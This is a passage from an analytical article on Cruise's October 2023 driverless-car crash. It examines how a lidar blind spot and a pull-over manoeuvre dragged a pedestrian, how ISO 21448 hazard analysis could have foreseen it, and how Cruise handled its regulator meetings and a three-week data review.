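The second step is also easy to imagine, because human drivers have dragged people under their cars before, sometimes while fleeing a crash. A panicking driver and a faulty collision detection subsystem go wrong in different ways, so those cases would be a poor guide to the fault in Cruise's software. But an engineer could still start with the outcome and ask how a driverless car could produce it.

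Koopman attributes the crash to functional insufficiencies, cases where nothing is broken but the design falls short. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses such problems. Developers who follow it look for these shortcomings and the conditions that trigger them. They then try to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and to discover others.

In Cruise's case, the shortcoming was the lidar's poor view of anything low and close to the car. A person lying against the front bumper could expose it, and the dangerous result was an unwanted pull-over. The recalled software was already on the road when ISO published the standard, but an earlier version of the standard from 2019, written mainly for driver assistance, contained the same basic idea.

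Cruise's collision software treated unidentified objects as people, which allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit. But the choice between stopping and pulling over also depended partly on where the impact was, and the October crash showed no sign of a comparable safeguard for when the software got that location wrong. A cautious rule would have been to assume a frontal impact whenever tracking had been unreliable just before the collision.

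The best reason to think the danger was foreseeable is that Cruise's engineers had already designed the cars to sometimes stay still after hitting a person. To foresee the danger, they needed to ask what would happen if one of the system's inputs was wrong.

Cruise's preparations for its meeting with NHTSA on 3 October suggest how easily that question could be overlooked. According to the Quinn Emanuel report filed by Cruise, one draft answer was "We have not identified a fault in AV response". If a fault means a broken part or a program that departs from its design, that answer was defensible, but it did not rule out the kind of danger ISO 21448 covers.

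Before the meeting, NHTSA asked Cruise whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped underneath. At the meeting, a regulator asked whether remote assistance and the sensors could detect this, and Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered yes to both. His answers were true at most of what the equipment could pick up, because the software had not recognised that the pedestrian was trapped.

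Someone at the meeting also said that moving the car while a pedestrian was underneath it was the last thing anyone should do. At least two Cruise employees recalled that Wood said this first and the regulator repeated it, while a third thought the regulator said it and Wood agreed. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer, remembered Wood saying only that first responders had told Cruise not to move the car.

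The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters repeatedly told remote assistance to keep the car parked, so it is not an admission that Cruise had considered the danger before the crash. But it does show that the rule was obvious once people faced the situation. Nobody asked for data or a simulation before agreeing to it, and the firefighters had not needed any.

A thorough hazard analysis of a driverless car would produce a very long list, and any item on it can look obvious in hindsight. Cruise's engineers would also have had to weigh the danger to a trapped pedestrian against the danger of leaving a car in a traffic lane, where another vehicle might hit it. An analyst could have listed the trapped pedestrian, noted that the car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, and gone on to the next item. But a person under a moving car is a severe enough hazard to deserve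 closer analysis, and the safeguard depended on a measurement taken when the sensors might detect very little.

It is not known whether Cruise's engineers considered the case. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent left Cruise's safety processes out of their investigations, although Safe Autonomy notes that Cruise had initially said it would address them. Koopman says it is unclear whether Cruise recorded the risk and accepted it or never recorded it. Cruise might also have recorded it and believed that the emergency stop had dealt with it. Accepting the risk would have been bad judgement, failing to record it would point to a gap in the analysis, and trusting the emergency stop would mean that nobody had tested it hard enough.

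The California DMV seems to have thought that Cruise's hazard analysis needed improvement. Before it would consider restoring the company's permits, it wanted Cruise to show how it had changed its analysis of hazards to people outside vehicles. It also asked for a full analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop had posed an unreasonable risk.

### What the three-week review shows

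Cruise worked out what its car had done much faster than how often another car might do the same. At 6.25 a.m. on 3 October, West told other senior leaders that the car had been "looking for pull over" after a "low collision", according to the messages Luu transcribes. Shortly after noon, engineers presented a detailed analysis of the car's movement. Cruise took until 23 October to search its past driving data and simulate similar situations. It said the review took that long because the circumstances were so rare and the search so extensive.

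Vogt had therefore called the crash extremely rare before anyone had done the work to find out whether it was. The later estimate was consistent with his description. But the supposed rarity of the danger had been a reason to keep driving on 3 October, and by 26 October Cruise was using an estimate of it to help justify stopping.

The delay suggests that Cruise had no existing estimate of how often a car might pull over with someone underneath. If its engineers had studied the danger before, they would presumably have had test scenarios to rerun and an earlier figure to revise. But the delay is only weak evidence that they had never considered the danger. They could have listed it as a hazard without calculating its frequency, and even a well-prepared company would want to check its work carefully after such an injury.

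In reply to West's message, Vogt first suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought might be "quite powerful". That simulation could have helped Cruise argue that its software would not have hit the woman in the first place, but Cruise would have learned nothing from it about the pull-over.

The review is stronger evidence that Cruise could have investigated the danger earlier. It used stored driving data and simulation, both of which Cruise already had, and it took three weeks, while the affected software had been in use for nearly two years. Cruise could not have spent three weeks on every accident its engineers could think of, but this one combined a very severe injury with a manoeuvre that its cars made by design.

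An earlier simulation might still have missed the problem. If it had given the software a clear view of the person, rather than of just one raised leg, the software would probably have placed the impact at the front of the car and made an emergency stop. Cruise had the car's recording to work from after the crash, but before it, an engineer would have had to think of simulating the blocked view as well as the person on the ground.
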